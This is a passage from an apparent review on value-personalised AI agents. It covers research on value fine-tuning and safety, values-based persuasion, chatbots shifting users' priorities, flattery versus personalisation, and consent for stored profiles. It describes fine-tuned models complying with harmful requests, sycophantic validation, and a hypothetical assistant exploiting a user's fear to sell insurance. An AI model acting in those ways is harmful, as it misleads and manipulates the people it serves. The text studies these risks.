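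### Safety after training a model on values

Training a model to express a value can change how it handles dangerous requests. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied models fine-tuned on Schwartz values such as benevolence and achievement. These models were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning, and slightly riskier in standard safety tests than models fine-tuned for other purposes. The second comparison suggests that part of the risk comes from fine-tuning in general.

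Choi and colleagues attribute the problem to the models writing in line with their values, which can amplify harmful content. For instance, a model trained to value power might answer a question about a controlling relationship with tactics for staying in control. They also found significant correlations between particular values and safety risks, and proposed prompt instructions to make such models safer.

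In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested 15 values that describe how a model talks, such as empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. For each value, they took pairs of replies from four existing datasets, where only one reply in each pair expressed the value, and used direct preference optimisation to train eight small open models to prefer that reply. They also instructed the trained models to express the value. Then they gave the models 500 harmful instructions and had another model judge whether each reply complied.

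Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity, which sounds harmless, reduced refusals even more, so a value's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Because every instruction in the test was harmful, the results don't show whether the more cautious models would also refuse harmless requests.

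All 15 values made the models use more empathetic and validating language. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, but validating someone's feelings differs from agreeing with their mistakes. The increase appeared even for violence and deception, so it may come partly from the datasets, which reward friendly replies, rather than from the values. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since human annotators found empathy in only 38% of the examples selected for it.

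These studies use different values, training methods and safety tests, so the increase in refusals for some of Arora and colleagues' values doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' warning. Both are reasons to run safety tests on each value a developer adds and the combinations users will get. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters would need such tests too.

### Shared values and persuasion

A profile of what someone cares about could also help an agent persuade them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied conversations between people from 2013 to 2015 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. A language model labelled which of the nineteen Schwartz values each person endorsed or opposed.

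In conversations on 135 posts, the researchers compared the values that the poster and the commenter had expressed by the end. For each standard deviation of additional distance between those values, the odds of a delta were about 32% lower (a coefficient of −0.38). The distance in the opening exchange was not significantly related to success.

The 704 commenters studied succeeded slightly more often when the values they usually expressed in other discussions were close to those the poster expressed at the start. Their odds of success were about 8% lower for each standard deviation of distance between the two sets of values. Successful commenters didn't depart further from their usual values than unsuccessful ones.

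Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as a sign that persuasive commenters increasingly emphasise values the poster cares about. But the study is observational, and posters who have been won over may instead start to repeat the commenter's concerns, which would also bring their expressed values closer together. Successful conversations were also longer (3.8 comments on average, compared with 2.6), and the analysis doesn't adjust for length because the researchers consider it part of how persuasion might work.

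An AI agent with a profile might persuade people more, though the study doesn't show this. The possibility is a reason for caution, because Omar might scrutinize an argument less if it is framed in his values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh warn that such framing could bypass critical reflection or exploit people's vulnerabilities. A bank's assistant that has recorded Omar's fear of losing his income could use that fear to sell him insurance he doesn't need.

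### Do conversations change people's own priorities?

An agent may influence a user's priorities without trying to persuade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma posted online, wrote advice and answered a third of the 57-item values questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay.

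Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to about ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or advocating any values. A control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers measured personal focus by subtracting the importance of conservation and self-transcendence values from that of openness and self-enhancement values, using ratings from 1 to 6. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects were small to medium, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement. Participants' ratings of concern for others hardly changed, but its relative importance fell because their ratings rose overall.

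By the third round, a few minutes later, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. Influence can last longer when a chatbot is trying to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

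The researchers suspect that the shift reflects the models' leaning towards Western, individualistic values, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time could explain some of the change. Participants gave advice rather than making decisions about their own lives, and the researchers didn't score which side the advice took. The experiment therefore shows a brief change in reported priorities, but provides no evidence that this change affects decisions.

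Even a brief change could matter if it happens while Omar is deciding. An agent that updated his profile right after a conversation might also record its own influence as one of his priorities, then use that record to shape its next reply. To avoid this, Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring priorities before the conversation, independently of it, or after a delay.

### Reflecting values without flattering the user

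Arora and colleagues' results, and the earlier finding that conversation history can make models excuse users' behaviour, show why developers need to distinguish personalisation from flattery. An agent can reflect Ruth's values by giving more attention to the considerations she cares about most, but it flatters her if it tries to please her by misstating the facts or changing its assessment of her plan.

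Suppose a user who values independence wants to open a shop, but her savings would last four months and the shop needs a year to break even. To reflect her values, the agent could begin with how much control the shop would give her and suggest ways to test the idea without taking on a partner. It must still tell her that her savings will run out before the shop breaks even. An agent that flattered her would call the plan brave and not mention the shortfall.

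A developer could check for flattery by submitting the same plan with Ruth's profile and with Omar's. The order of the considerations and the recommendation may differ, but the estimated costs, the chance of failure and any serious warnings should stay the same. The developer could also submit a plan that clearly works against the user's top value. If Omar wants to put his savings into a single risky investment, an agent that reflects his concern for security should object, while a flattering agent would find a reason to approve.

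### Consent, stored profiles and disclosure

A profile of a user's values can reveal personal information the user didn't mean to share. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh warn that people may find inferred profiles intrusive, and that selecting content to match someone's values could isolate them from other views. If Omar uses an assistant that the family firm pays for, his relatives could see a record of how much he wants independence and infer that he is thinking of leaving.

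Consent should therefore cover each use separately. Omar may be happy for the agent to use his questionnaire scores in a conversation about his career, but not to infer new values from his private messages, keep them for years or pass them to an advertiser. His messages also describe other people, who have not consented. Similarly, Ruth's record could describe her brother as someone who resents change. If the agent only needs to know that he will take over her work, it can avoid storing judgments about him.

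The agent should also tell users when their profile has shaped a reply. For example, it could say that it gave extra weight to security and offer to show the answer without it. Chen and colleagues cite the argument that manipulation works by infiltrating someone's decision-making instead of engaging with it openly, and that companies can use personalisation techniques for their own ends. Telling users how their profile affected a reply reduces this risk by giving them a chance to object.

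Disclosure has limits. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which warnings didn't reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant, and in their own experiment participants' opinions of the models didn't predict whose priorities shifted. Users can't be expected to detect and resist every influence, so developers also need to restrict how the agent uses the profile. A rule could allow the agent to use it to choose which considerations to discuss, but never to sell something or keep the user talking. This would protect Omar even if he never reads the notice.

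Users should also be able to withdraw consent, which is easier with some methods than others. With Poole and Jahanbakhsh's shared adapters, the agent only has to delete the user's nineteen scores. If a developer instead trained a separate model on Omar's conversations, deleting his profile would not remove the information about him in the model's weights.
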